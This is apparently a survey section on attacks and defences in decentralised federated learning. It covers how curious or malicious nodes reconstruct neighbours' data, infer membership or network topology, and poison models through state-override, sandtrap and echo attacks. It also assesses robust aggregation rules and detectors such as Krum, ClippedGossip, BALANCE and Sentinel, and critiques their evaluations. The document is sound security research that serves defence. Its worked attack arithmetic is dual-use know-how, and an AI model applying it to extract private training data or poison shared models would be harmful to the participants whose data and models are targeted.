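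Pasquini and colleagues identify three situations in which a curious node can work out how local training changed a neighbour's model. In the first round, all nodes normally start from the same parameters. Late in training, the models converge, so the attacker's own model is almost the same as the victim's. At any stage, an attacker connected to all of the victim's other neighbours has received every model in the victim's average. For example, suppose the victim's previous value for a parameter was 0.2, the attacker's was 0.3 and a third node's was 0.4, so the victim's average is 0.3. If the victim then sends 0.27, its local training must have changed the value by −0.03.

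The attacker does not need to know in advance who the victim's neighbours are. It can average every combination of the models it received in the previous round and compare each average with the victim's new model. One training step moves the model only slightly, so the right combination should give the closest match. The attacker needs to stay connected to the victim for only two consecutive rounds, so occasional changes of neighbours do not prevent the attack.

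A malicious node can also choose the parameters its victim uses to compute the next gradient. Suppose the victim holds 0.2, an honest neighbour sends 0.4, and the attacker wants the victim's average to be 5. The attacker sends 14.4, since (0.2 + 0.4 + 14.4)/3 = 5. Pasquini and colleagues call this a state-override attack. They used it to make the victim's gradient reveal more about individual images, and recovered images from batches of 64.

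Robust aggregation rules hampered this attack in the researchers' tests but did not stop it completely. The researchers also point out that these rules weaken privacy, because they protect a node by giving more weight to its own model and less to its neighbours', so the model it sends out reflects its own data more strongly.

### Membership inference

Membership inference reveals less than a reconstructed image but can still do harm. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease. The attack works because models usually make smaller errors on examples they were trained on than on new ones.

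In the simplest version, the attacker runs the example through the model and guesses that it was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class, so a probability of 99 per cent gives a loss of 0.01 and 60 per cent gives 0.51. With a threshold of 0.1, the attacker would count the first example as a member and the second as a non-member. An attacker who does not know the correct label can use the model's confidence in its top answer instead. Both versions wrongly count easy new examples as members.

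An attacker can also train a classifier to make the decision. *Design and Implementation of a Privacy Auditing Component* (Gao, 2024) traces this approach to Shokri and colleagues, who proposed the first membership inference attack on machine learning models. The attacker collects data that resemble the victim's and trains several shadow models to imitate the victim's model. It trains each one on only part of the data, so it knows which examples were members. It then trains a classifier to tell members from non-members using the shadow models' outputs, and applies it to the outputs of the victim's model. Shokri and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each class the model can predict. In a DFL network with non-IID data, an attacker may struggle to find data that resemble the victim's closely enough.

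A third version compares the gradient for a suspected example with the victim's update. If the two point in nearly the same direction, the example was probably in the training data. Li and colleagues report that this can work better than thresholds in federated learning.

#### How topology and training stage matter

Pasquini and colleagues compared DFL with server-based learning by running a threshold attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right half the time. They used the best possible threshold, which a real attacker would have to estimate. Because the two systems learn at different speeds, the researchers compared them at equal levels of overfitting, measured as the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data.

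While the DFL nodes' models still differed widely, the attack was more successful than in server-based learning, because each node's model mostly reflected its own data. The attack worked even when the average of the nodes' models showed almost no overfitting. At that point, a client attacking the server's global model did little better than guess. Once the DFL models had converged, the attack was about equally successful in both systems.

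Before that point, when the models are close but not yet identical, an attacker can do better by exaggerating whatever is distinctive about the victim's model. Suppose three nodes, the attacker, the victim and one other, have values of 0.50, 0.53 and 0.50 for some parameter. The attacker multiplies the victim's value by three and subtracts the other two, which gives 0.59. This increases the victim's difference from the rest from 0.03 to 0.09. Pasquini and colleagues call this functional marginalization. When the models are far apart, it does worse than attacking the received model directly, because the other models are a poor guide to what the victim learned from the network. An attacker can measure how far apart the models are and choose the better method.

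In random networks of 36 nodes, membership inference became less successful as the number of neighbours per node rose from 3 to 24, because each model was then shaped by more data from other nodes. Larger networks, of 64 and 128 nodes, were more vulnerable. A malicious node can also make its neighbours leak more information by sending each neighbour's model back to it, which makes the neighbour overfit to its own data. This "echo attack" widened the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data to about four times its normal size.

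Gao tested known attacks in DFL and found that most were much less effective than against models trained in the ordinary way by one party. This is compatible with the earlier results, because DFL can leak less than training by one party and still leak more than training with a server. Gao also found that a participant's success at inferring membership often depended on its place in the network.

### Reconstructing data from distant nodes

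A node that trusts all its neighbours can still be exposed to nodes further away. Its neighbours blend its model with others before passing anything on, but *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) shows that an attacker can sometimes undo the blending.

They start with a simpler task than training, in which each node holds one private number and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' numbers. Suppose three nodes are connected in a row. The attacker holds 2, its neighbour holds 4, and the far node holds 9. In the first round, the neighbour sends 4. It then averages 2, 4 and 9, and sends the result, 5, in the second round. The attacker knows the second message is a third of the sum of all three numbers, so it can calculate the far node's number as 3 × 5 − 2 − 4 = 9.

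In a larger network, each message gives the attacker one linear equation. After $t$ rounds of averaging, neighbour $i$ sends

$$\sum_k (W^t)_{ik}\,x_k$$

where $x_k$ is node $k$'s private number and $W$ is the matrix of averaging weights. The attacker has to know the topology and the weights, from which it can calculate every coefficient $(W^t)_{ik}$. It then solves the equations by elimination, as in school algebra.

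Some numbers remain hidden however many rounds the attacker observes. If the attacker's neighbour has two other neighbours with the same weights and no further connections, every message the attacker receives reflects only the sum of their two numbers, so the attacker cannot separate them. Because the coefficients do not depend on the private data, anyone who knows the network can work out which nodes are exposed before the averaging starts. El Mrini and colleagues suggest using this calculation to audit a network.

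In random networks, a single attacker could typically recover the values of many nodes beyond its neighbours. Attackers recovered a larger share of nodes' values when the network was denser or more attackers colluded. In a network of Facebook friends, attackers recovered values mostly from people in their own social cluster, but sometimes from others. An attacker's number of neighbours best predicted how many values it could recover, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

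#### From averaging to training

Training makes the equations harder to solve because each node's gradient changes every round, which adds new unknowns. El Mrini and colleagues treat each node's gradient as a constant plus random noise. They subtract the effect of the attackers' own models from the messages, then look for the constant gradients that best fit what remains. Finally, they reconstruct each node's data from its gradient, by division for a single-layer model and by gradient inversion for a deeper one.

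The reconstruction attack was tested on a row of 31 nodes, each with one image, with the attacker at one end. With a single-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, the attacker obtained informative reconstructions from nodes up to 28 steps away. With a small convolutional network on MNIST, the reconstructions were accurate up to 26 steps away. In a network of 15 nodes based on marriages between families in fifteenth-century Florence, most nodes, except those at the edge of the network, could reconstruct the images of a large proportion of the others.

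These conditions strongly favour the attacker. El Mrini and colleagues began the attack when the models had nearly converged, and used learning rates as low as 0.000001, so that the gradients hardly changed. They acknowledge that real gradients do not usually fit their assumption, although the attack tolerates small departures from it. They also argue, but did not test, that other methods of gradient inversion could handle nodes with more than one example. The experiments show that distance alone does not protect a node's data, but not how much an attacker could recover from a network in ordinary use.

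Changing the connections between nodes does not reliably prevent the attack either. The equations still hold if the attacker knows the weights in each round, and a changing network may bring the attacker into direct contact with more nodes. Secure aggregation does not prevent the attack in general, because each sum it reveals gives the attacker another linear equation. However, *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (2023) proves that exact reconstruction from such sums is impossible in one class of topologies.

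### Inferring the topology

Knowing the topology helps both kinds of attacker. El Mrini and colleagues' method requires it to set up the equations, and a poisoner can use it to choose which nodes to compromise. In *Network Structures as an Attack Surface*, Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025) argue that existing privacy protections, including differential privacy (adding calibrated random noise), wrongly assume that attackers do not know the network's structure.

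Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested in *From Models to Network Topologies* whether an attacker can infer the connections between nodes from their models. Connected nodes average each other's models in every round, so their models should be more alike than those of unconnected nodes. The team considered six measures of this similarity and chose two. The first, relative loss, is the error of one node's model on another node's data, and is lower for connected nodes. The second, cosine similarity, measures how closely two lists of parameters point in the same direction, and requires only the models. In a star network of 20 nodes trained on Fashion-MNIST, every connected pair had a higher cosine similarity than any unconnected pair.

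An attacker who knows some of the connections can use them as labelled examples. Feng and colleagues' first method, EDGEPRE, trains a small neural network on these examples to predict whether any other pair of nodes is connected. INFERGAT, for attackers who know no connections, uses a graph neural network to estimate them from the signals.

The tests covered six datasets and many topologies, including 27 taken from real communication networks. The table gives the range of average results across the datasets, in per cent. AUC is the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen connected pair higher than an unconnected one, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

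| What the attacker knows | Signal | Method | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, all data, some connections | Relative loss | EDGEPRE | 85–89 | 83–87 |
| All models, some connections | Cosine similarity | EDGEPRE | 79–83 | 72–80 |
| All models, all data | Relative loss | INFERGAT | 66–89 | 69–88 |
| All models | Cosine similarity | INFERGAT | 59–67 | 76–81 |

The F1 scores make the attack look stronger than it is. When the attacker knew some of the connections, logistic regression had an F1 score of about 80 per cent on most datasets, even though its AUC was 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Judged by AUC, the new methods clearly recover information about the topology but make many mistakes. They are also not always the best choice, as Feng and colleagues suggest. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, when the attacker had all models and data but knew no connections, the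 standard clustering method k-means reached an AUC of 93 per cent, against 69 per cent for INFERGAT.

A larger limitation is that the attacker has every node's model in all four cases. A single DFL node could get them all only by connecting to every other node. An eavesdropper who could read every model in transit would already see which machines were communicating. The attack therefore makes most sense for colluding nodes that together have neighbours throughout the network. Feng and colleagues define a fifth case, in which the attacker has only some of the models, but leave it for future work. Pasquini and colleagues' trick of averaging different combinations of models needs less access, but it reveals only the connections of a victim whose neighbours all send their models to the attacker.

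Some training conditions make connections easier to infer. On CIFAR-10, the attack became more accurate when nodes made ten passes over their data in each round instead of three, and less accurate when the data were non-IID. When the attacker knew none of the connections beforehand, the attack did worse in larger networks. Adding noise under differential privacy reduced F1 from 89 to 69 per cent in a random network of ten nodes where each pair had an even chance of being connected. That is close to the 67 per cent an attacker would score by guessing that every pair is connected when half of them are.

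### Does DFL leak more than server-based learning?

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no DFL topology protects honest nodes from a curious participant as well as server-based learning does, because a client in server-based learning sees only averages. In DFL, sparse networks make membership inference easier, while dense ones give each attacker more models from which to work out its neighbours' gradients. They also show that a node with enough connections can learn as much as a curious server, and DFL may have many such nodes, whereas server-based learning has only one server.

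Yu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for a different kind of DFL. In joint optimisation, training and agreement happen in a single calculation instead of separate steps. Each node minimises its own error plus extra terms that push its model towards those of its neighbours. Instead of models, neighbours exchange auxiliary variables, which set these terms. Whenever node $i$ finishes the calculation exactly, its gradient $\nabla f_i$ satisfies

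$$\nabla f_i(\theta_i) + \sum_j B_{ij} z_{ij} + \rho\, d_i \theta_i = 0$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the auxiliary variable that node $i$ holds for its link with neighbour $j$, $B_{ij}$ is a plus or minus sign, $d_i$ is the number of neighbours and $\rho$ is a constant. Anyone who knows the model and all the auxiliary variables can therefore calculate the gradient.

To prevent this, the nodes choose random starting values for the auxiliary variables and send them over encrypted links. They then send only the changes to these variables, unencrypted. An eavesdropper can add up the changes but does not know the starting values, which act as a mask over the gradient. If a gradient is 0.3 in one round and 0.2 in the next, and the mask is 5, the eavesdropper can calculate 5.3 and 5.2. Subtracting one from the other cancels the mask, so the eavesdropper learns that the gradient fell by 0.1, but not the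 gradient itself. The masks also cancel when the eavesdropper adds up the masked gradients of a connected group of honest nodes, so it learns the sum of their gradients too.

Yu and colleagues measure leakage by mutual information, the amount by which the attacker's observations reduce its uncertainty about the private data. They prove that this DFL protocol leaks no more than server-based learning with the same attackers. How much less it leaks depends on the model, and with logistic regression they found no difference. If a node has only one example, the attacker can recover it by dividing the change in the weight gradient by the change in the bias gradient, just as it can by dividing the gradients themselves.

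With neural networks, however, an attacker in a 50-node network reconstructed images consistently less accurately from changes in DFL gradients than from server-based learning. The difference grew late in training, when the gradients hardly changed from one round to the next. The attacker also had to try every possible label, because the sign of a gradient change does not reveal the correct one. Membership inference was also less successful against DFL.

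The advantage shrinks as more nodes collude and disappears when only one honest node remains, because the sum of the honest gradients is then that node's own gradient. It also disappears for an honest node whose neighbours all collude, even if other nodes elsewhere are honest. An earlier analysis, *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound For Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023), also finds that leakage depends heavily on the network's robustness against attacks.

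The two teams made different assumptions:

| | Pasquini and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DFL protocol | Training, then averaging | Joint optimisation |
| Attackers | One curious or malicious node | Colluding curious nodes and an eavesdropper on every link |
| What the attacker sees in server-based learning | The average model, as a client, or every update, as the server | Every client's gradients |
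| Main evidence | Membership inference experiments | A proof and gradient inversion experiments |

The comparison depends heavily on what the attacker can see in server-based learning. Yu and colleagues assume that clients send their gradients unencrypted, because encrypting every message would add too much overhead. With encrypted links and a trustworthy server, a curious client would see only averages, so their proof would not show that DFL leaks less. The proof is still relevant to participants who distrust the server, since a curious server sees every client's gradients even if the links are encrypted.

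*Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (2024) also uses mutual information and finds that DFL generally leaks less in practical scenarios. Li and colleagues conclude in their survey that the answer may depend on the network, the attackers and the needs of the system. They are not neutral, because two of the four also wrote the joint optimisation paper.

The survey also found that most DFL systems train and average separately, and that few use joint optimisation. The privacy advantage that Yu and colleagues proved does not extend to systems that train and average separately. Compared with these systems, server-based learning better protects a participant who trusts the server but not the other participants. A participant who distrusts the server can use DFL to avoid it, but must then let its neighbours see its individual models.

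## Detecting anomalous models received from neighbours

A DFL node receives each neighbour's model separately, so it can check each one for signs of poisoning before averaging it into its own. Anomaly detectors do this without labelled examples of attacks, by looking for models that differ too much from the others or from the node's own. This works well when honest models are similar, but they can differ a great deal when nodes hold very different data.

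### Comparing the models with one another

Researchers designed the best-known rules for servers, which can compare the models of all their clients. A DFL node applies the same rules to its own model and those of its neighbours. Suppose a node compares seven models, two of them malicious. For one parameter, the honest models have the values 0.20, 0.24, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.34, and both malicious models have the value 5. The plain average is 1.61, far outside the honest range.

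The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, which is 0.27 here. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Dropping two from each end leaves 0.25, 0.27 and 0.34, which average 0.29.

Krum selects one whole model instead. It gives model $i$ the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in C_i} \lVert \theta_i - \theta_j \rVert^2$$

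where $C_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ models closest to model $i$. Here $n$ is the number of models compared and $f$ is the number of malicious ones that the rule should withstand. With seven models and two attackers, each score covers the three closest models. The model with the value 0.24 has the lowest score, 0.0026, so the node adopts it. Each malicious model scores about 44. Real models have many parameters, and Krum measures the distance over all of them at once.

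All three rules need an honest majority among the models they compare. Suppose the values are instead 0.24, 0.25, 0.27 and four copies of 5. The median is then 5 and the trimmed mean is 3.42. Krum also chooses 5, because each malicious model is identical to three others and so scores 0. No rule that treats all the models alike could identify the honest group from these values alone.

A server with 100 clients can often count on most of them being honest, but a DFL node may have very few models to compare. In a ring, it has only its own model and those of its two neighbours. The median resists one malicious neighbour but not two. Krum cannot score the models, because $n - f - 2$ is zero with three models and one attacker. Its guarantee against one attacker requires at least five models. *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso, 2023)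 concludes that such rules are unreliable where participants can choose their connections, and that they fail in a ring.

Even with an honest majority, attackers can choose values within the honest range. In the first example, two attackers who sent 0.20 instead of 5 would lower the median to 0.24, and their value would not look abnormal. The LIE attack applies small shifts like this to every parameter.

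### Using the node's own model as a reference

A node can always trust its own model, so several rules compare each received model with that one instead of looking for a majority. One such rule, UBAR, keeps the neighbours' models closest to the node's own, then drops those with larger errors on the node's data. But *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a node using UBAR has to know what share of its neighbours is malicious.

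He, Karimireddy and Jaggi avoided this requirement in 2022 with ClippedGossip, also called Self-Centered Clipping. It rejects no models, but limits how far each one can pull the node's own:

$$\theta_i^{+} = \sum_j w_{ij}\bigl(\theta_i + \text{clip}(\theta_j - \theta_i,\ \tau_i)\bigr), \qquad \text{clip}(z, \tau) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert z \rVert}\right) z$$

If a neighbour's model is further than the radius $\tau_i$ from the node's own model, the node moves it closer, to exactly that distance, before averaging. Suppose a node holds 0.30 for a single parameter, an honest neighbour sends 0.50, a malicious one sends 30, and the radius is 0.25. The node leaves the honest value unchanged because it is only 0.20 away, but reduces the malicious value's distance from 29.7 to 0.25, which changes it from 30 to 0.55. Averaging the three values with equal weights then gives 0.45, compared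 with 10.27 under plain averaging.

The radius is difficult to choose. If it is too large, attackers gain influence. If it is too small, the nodes learn little from one another and become easier targets for inference attacks. The ideal radius is

$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta_i}\sum_{j \in H} w_{ij}\lVert \theta_i - \theta_j \rVert^2}$$

where $H$ is the set of honest nodes and $\delta_i$ is the total weight that node $i$ gives to malicious neighbours. A real node cannot calculate this, because it doesn't know which neighbours are malicious. He and colleagues used a fixed radius of 1 in their experiments.

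"Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip" tests its clipping rule against the dissensus attack, which pushes honest models apart to prevent agreement. In the earlier network of three nodes, honest node X holds 0.2 and honest node Y holds 0.6. Suppose the attacker sends −0.4 to X and 1.2 to Y. Under plain averaging, X moves to 0.13 and Y to 0.67, so the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.53. With ClippedGossip's ideal radius of 0.4, the attacker can pull X down by no more than Y pulls it up, so X stays at 0.2. Y stays at 0.6 for the same reason. Clipping stops the attacker from driving the two nodes apart, but in such a small network the attacker can still prevent them from converging. If X had another honest neighbour at 0.6, the honest models would outweigh the malicious one.

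#### Attacks that clipping does not stop

Raynal and colleagues show that an attacker can do much more damage to ClippedGossip than the dissensus attack does. They use the state-override attack to replace every honest node's model with one the attacker chooses. They also introduce the sandtrap attack, which isolates a single victim. The attacker sends the victim a model that cancels out everything the victim receives from honest neighbours, so the victim learns only from its own data. The other nodes receive an average of the honest models without the victim's.

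The researchers tested both attacks with eight honest nodes and one attacker. They split MNIST by class, so different nodes had different digits, and trained for 300 rounds. The nodes formed either a torus (a grid whose opposite edges are joined) or a dumbbell (two groups with a narrow connection). The table gives the honest nodes' accuracy in per cent.

| | Torus, ideal radius | Torus, fixed radius | Dumbbell, ideal radius | Dumbbell, fixed radius |
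|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.9 | 87.0 | 62.6 | 80.8 |
| State-override | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Sandtrap, victim | 15.4 | 9.2 | 23.5 | 9.0 |
| Sandtrap, other honest nodes | 62.1 | 49.4 | 43.3 | 35.3 |

In the state-override test, the attacker's target was a model with every parameter set to zero, whose predictions are no better than chance. The models of the attacker's neighbours were close to the target after a few rounds, and the whole network had converged to it by halfway through training. Clipping limits the attacker's influence in each round, but the attacker pushes in the same direction every time, so the effects add up. The attack succeeded even with the ideal clipping radius.

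These tests favour the attacker in some ways. The attacker sees every message in the network, including those between nodes it has no connection to, and splitting the data by class makes each node depend heavily on the others. Raynal and colleagues still conclude that decentralised learning is always less robust than learning with a server, because the attacker can see individual models and send each neighbour a different one. Their argument applies to any aggregation rule, but they tested only one.

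#### Rejecting models instead of clipping them

Fang and colleagues' rule, BALANCE, offers a partial answer to this criticism. They designed it for an attacker that knows everything about the system, including the honest nodes' data, and can send different models to different neighbours. In round $t$ of $T$, node $i$ accepts the model from neighbour $j$ only if

$$\lVert \theta_i - \theta_j \rVert \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \lVert \theta_i \rVert$$

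where $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ are positive constants. The node then averages the accepted models and mixes the result with its own model in a fixed proportion.

The limit shrinks during training because honest models should become more alike. If $\gamma$ is 0.3 and $\kappa$ is 1, a neighbour's model may differ from the node's own by 30 per cent of the length of the node's parameter vector at the start, and by 11 per cent at the end. The limit restricts both length and direction. At 30 per cent, an accepted model is between 0.7 and 1.3 times as long as the node's own and has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with it. A node would therefore reject a reversed or strongly boosted model, as well as the extreme values required for a state-override attack to succeed in one round. An attacker can still send models just inside the limit every round, although the shrinking limit makes this less effective.

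Fang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, BALANCE brings the honest nodes' models close to the best model if the error function is strongly convex (bowl-shaped), and otherwise close to a point where the gradient is zero. Unlike UBAR, BALANCE does not require a node to know how many of its neighbours are malicious. It also works without a fully connected network or extra messages. In their tests with five datasets, nine attacks and 12 networks, it outperformed earlier defences for DFL. However, they describe ClippedGossip as shrinking any received model that is longer than the node's own to the same length, which differs from the original rule. If they also tested it in that form, the comparison reveals little about the original rule.

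In Gabrielli and Tolomei's work, well-placed attackers planted backdoors despite BALANCE. Fang and colleagues' proof does not rule out such backdoors, because a backdoored model can be accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Testing models on local data

Two models can have different parameters and still perform equally well, so some detectors also measure how a neighbour's model performs. *Sentinel* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) combines such a test with a similarity filter and a limit on the magnitude of the parameters.

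The node first calculates the cosine similarity between each layer of its own model and the corresponding layer of each received model. It then averages the results for each received model and discards any model whose average is below a threshold. This quick check removes the most suspicious models before the slower test on data.

The node then runs the remaining models on a small set of its own examples, which it has kept out of training. The set contains at least 300 examples. For each neighbour, it averages the losses from this round and all earlier ones. If $\bar\ell_j$ is the average for neighbour $j$ and $\bar\ell_i$ is the average for the node's own model, the neighbour's weight is

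$$w_j = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(\bar\ell_j - \bar\ell_i,\ 0)}{\bar\ell_i}\right)$$

A neighbour whose model does at least as well as the node's own gets a weight of 1, and the node sets very small weights to zero. If the node's own loss is close to zero, a small constant replaces it in the denominator. As the node's own model improves, Sentinel reduces a neighbour's weight more for the same difference in loss. Early in training, the node's loss might be 1.0 and a neighbour's 1.3, which gives a weight of 0.74. Later, with losses of 0.2 and 0.5, the weight is 0.22.

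Finally, the node shrinks any layer of a received model that is longer than the corresponding layer of its own:

$$\tilde\theta_j = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\lVert \theta_i \rVert}{\lVert \theta_j \rVert}\right)\theta_j$$

This step targets boosted models, which can pass the similarity filter even when they are ten times too long, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. The published pseudocode inverts the scaling ratio, but the accompanying description is clear. The node's new model is the weighted average of the shrunken models and its own.

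The loss history may help an attacker that behaves honestly at first. Suppose an attacker sends honest models with a loss of 0.2 for nine rounds and then a poisoned model with a loss of 3.0. Its average loss is 0.48. If the node's own average is 0.2, the poisoned model gets a weight of 0.25, whereas without the history its weight would be less than one in a million. Models that fail the similarity filter never enter the history, so an attacker that fails this filter can return later without the failure affecting its average loss.

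#### Results on even and uneven data

Feng and colleagues tested Sentinel in a fully connected network of ten nodes with five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, tweets and shopping records. They made 10, 50 or 80 per cent of the nodes malicious. With IID data, Sentinel was the only rule tested that kept its normal F1 score on every dataset when the attackers gave their training examples random labels. When the attackers added noise to their models instead, Sentinel's largest loss of F1 was 4 points, on CIFAR-10 with 80 per cent of the nodes malicious. Krum and the trimmed mean cannot be expected to work when most nodes are malicious, but Sentinel does not need an honest majority because it compares each model with the node's own.

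In the tests with 80 per cent malicious nodes, only two nodes are honest. On MNIST, each has 6,000 training images, enough to train a good model alone, so a node that rejected every model it received would also have scored well. A comparison with nodes that train alone would show how much Sentinel's nodes gained from cooperation, but the five rules compared do not include training alone.

With non-IID data, Sentinel did worse than plain averaging even without an attack. The table shows F1 scores in per cent. For the non-IID tests, the researchers used a Dirichlet distribution with an alpha of 0.5.

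| Rule | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.3 | 94.1 | 76.4 | 59.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.2 | 96.3 | 76.2 | 63.6 |
| Krum | 93.5 | 90.8 | 67.1 | 37.5 |
| Sentinel | 95.1 | 89.4 | 75.4 | 44.8 |

Krum and Sentinel, which can discard whole models, lost the most performance on non-IID data. The trimmed mean, which drops only individual parameter values, did slightly better than plain averaging. Discarding a benign model does little harm when other nodes have similar data, but much more when that model is one of the few trained on a certain class.

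Krum defended against noisy models better than Sentinel did on non-IID data, and Sentinel did particularly badly when attackers changed labels. Feng and colleagues blame both of Sentinel's tests. The similarity filter rejects honest nodes with unusual data, and the loss test gives these nodes low weights because their models make more errors on the testing node's examples. They suggest adjusting the thresholds to the variation between nodes.

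### Why uneven data defeat similarity tests

An honest node with unusual data can change its model much as a poisoner would. For example, a node that has only pictures of dogs will raise the model's score for dogs and lower its score for cats. A malicious node that labels its cat pictures as dogs will do the same. The two models' parameters still differ because the images differ, but by less than those of a poisoned model and one trained on an even mix of cats and dogs.

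In *Leveraging MTD to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized FL with Non-IID Data* (2024), Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues used MNIST to train two honest models and one on data with flipped labels, then calculated the cosine similarity between the models.

| Data | Two honest models | Honest and poisoned models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 0.75 | about 0.50 | about 0.25 |
| Non-IID | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

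A threshold of 0.6 separates the honest models from the poisoned one when the data is IID, but with non-IID data it would make an honest node reject both of the other models. A threshold of 0.56 would separate these particular non-IID models, but the margin is so small that other honest models could easily fall below it. The measurement involves only three models, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

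Measuring distance instead of direction does not help much. If two models are equally long and have a cosine similarity of $c$, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2-2c}$ times their length. The honest non-IID models would be 0.91 lengths apart, and the honest and poisoned ones 0.96. A node using BALANCE with a limit of 0.3 would reject both, as well as the honest IID model, at 0.71. Models usually become more alike once nodes have averaged them for several rounds, so these figures may exaggerate the problem in later rounds. But a limit has to suit the particular network, and a node cannot measure how much honest models vary without knowing which are honest.

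Feng and colleagues combine similarity with loss, set the thresholds by clustering the models, and change neighbours when a model looks suspicious. Changing neighbours is a form of moving target defence.

### Newer detectors

Recent detectors use evidence beyond a single distance between models, such as a participant's past behaviour or the parts of an image that a model relies on. Two of them also have one participant at a time collect everyone's models, which avoids the problem of a node having too few models to compare. This makes these two closer to learning with a temporary server than to DFL in which every node averages for itself.

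#### AdaptiveShield

*AdaptiveShield* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025; a different team from Sentinel's) divides the clients into temporary groups, each with its own server, and a randomly chosen server combines the models of all the groups. To protect privacy, the system adds noise to the models and shuffles parameters among group members. Because this hides whose model is whose, the system measures each group's distance from the global model instead of each client's. It forms new groups at random after every round, so an honest client should not share the blame with the same attacker for long.

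Each client has a maliciousness index:

$$e^{(1-V) f_D + V f_A}$$

The deviation index $f_D$ reflects the average distance from the global model over all rounds. The anomaly index $f_A$ reflects how often a clustering algorithm has flagged the client's model. $V$ sets the balance between them and was 0.5 in the main tests. The system removes clients whose index exceeds

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma + \phi$$

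where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the indices, and $\alpha$ and $\phi$ are constants. It gives the remaining clients a lower learning rate the higher their index is, which limits the damage from attackers it has missed.

The researchers tested AdaptiveShield with 100 clients in ten groups and non-IID data. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.5 per cent without an attack. When attackers changed labels at random, accuracy fell to 44 per cent without a defence and 88 per cent with AdaptiveShield. In another attack, which the researchers call a backdoor although it has no trigger, attackers relabelled every 5 as an 8. The undefended model recognised only 1 per cent of the 5s, and AdaptiveShield raised overall accuracy from 77 to 92 per cent. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, AdaptiveShield reached about 60 per cent accuracy, while BALANCE stayed below 40 per cent.

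The comparison with BALANCE reflects the effects of privacy noise as well as detection ability. Feng and colleagues report that the noise greatly reduced the accuracy of the other defences, and it also makes honest models look further apart. AdaptiveShield's own threshold may be too strict when nobody is attacking. In the tests, $\alpha$ was set to 1, and in a normal distribution about 16 per cent of values are more than one standard deviation above the mean. Unless $\phi$ is large enough to compensate, the system would remove many honest clients. The researchers also acknowledge that if most clients are malicious, the defence penalises the honest ones.

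#### SwarmShield

In Justine, Manamohan and colleagues' *SwarmShield* (2026), the participants elect a leader in each round, based on trust scores that they record on a blockchain. The leader examines only the last layers of each model, on the grounds that poisoning affects these most. It compresses them with principal component analysis, which keeps the main patterns of variation, and groups similar models together. It then updates the trust score of participant $i$:

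$$T_i^{t} = (1-\alpha)\,T_i^{t-1} + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{\max_j d_j}\right) - \lambda k_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the model's distance from the centre of the main group, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the score changes, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for sending parameters that do not match a previously published fingerprint. The value of $k_i$ is 1 if they do not match and 0 if they do. The leader leaves out participants with low scores and weights the others by trust. The model furthest from the centre gains nothing in that round, even if every participant is honest.

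The main tests used three participants, one of them malicious. The attacker changed labels, added noise, or used FGSM and PGD, two methods that alter training examples slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with SwarmShield on CIFAR-10 and on a two-class set of heart recordings.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: without / with | Heart recordings: without / with |
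|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 / 58.0 | 99.3 / 98.8 |
| Flipped labels | 59.3 / 71.5 | 40.8 / 2.0 |
| Noise | 57.6 / 71.2 | 91.1 / 99.7 |
| FGSM | 57.3 / 70.8 | 86.8 / 98.2 |
| PGD | 57.5 / 71.3 | 93.2 / 50.0 |

Justine and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, but the attacks hardly affected the undefended model, so there was little damage to prevent. With SwarmShield, the model was also about 13 points more accurate under attack than with no attack. Removing an attacker cannot explain this, and some other difference between the runs seems more likely. A later test with ten clients, three of them malicious, gives a more believable estimate of 2 to 3 points of accuracy gained over plain averaging.

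Flipped labels defeated the defence on the heart recordings, where accuracy was 2 per cent. Guessing between two classes gives about 50 per cent, so the model had learned the attacker's labels almost perfectly. Justine and colleagues explain that the malicious updates looked like honest ones because the recordings themselves were unaltered. In another experiment, they increased the share of malicious clients from 30 to 50 per cent, and accuracy under label flipping fell from 81.6 to 2.4 per cent.

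#### ViCAM-DFL

Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ViCAM-DFL*, compare what the models respond to instead of comparing their parameters. They aim to catch attacks built with graph neural networks, such as the user isolation attack, which keep malicious models close to honest ones. The node runs the same test image through every neighbour's model and produces a heat map of the areas that most increase the score for a certain class. For position $(p,q)$ in the image, the heat is

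$$\text{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(p,q)}\right) A_k(p,q)\right)$$

where $y$ is the score for the class, $A_k$ is the output of the $k$-th filter in the neural network, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

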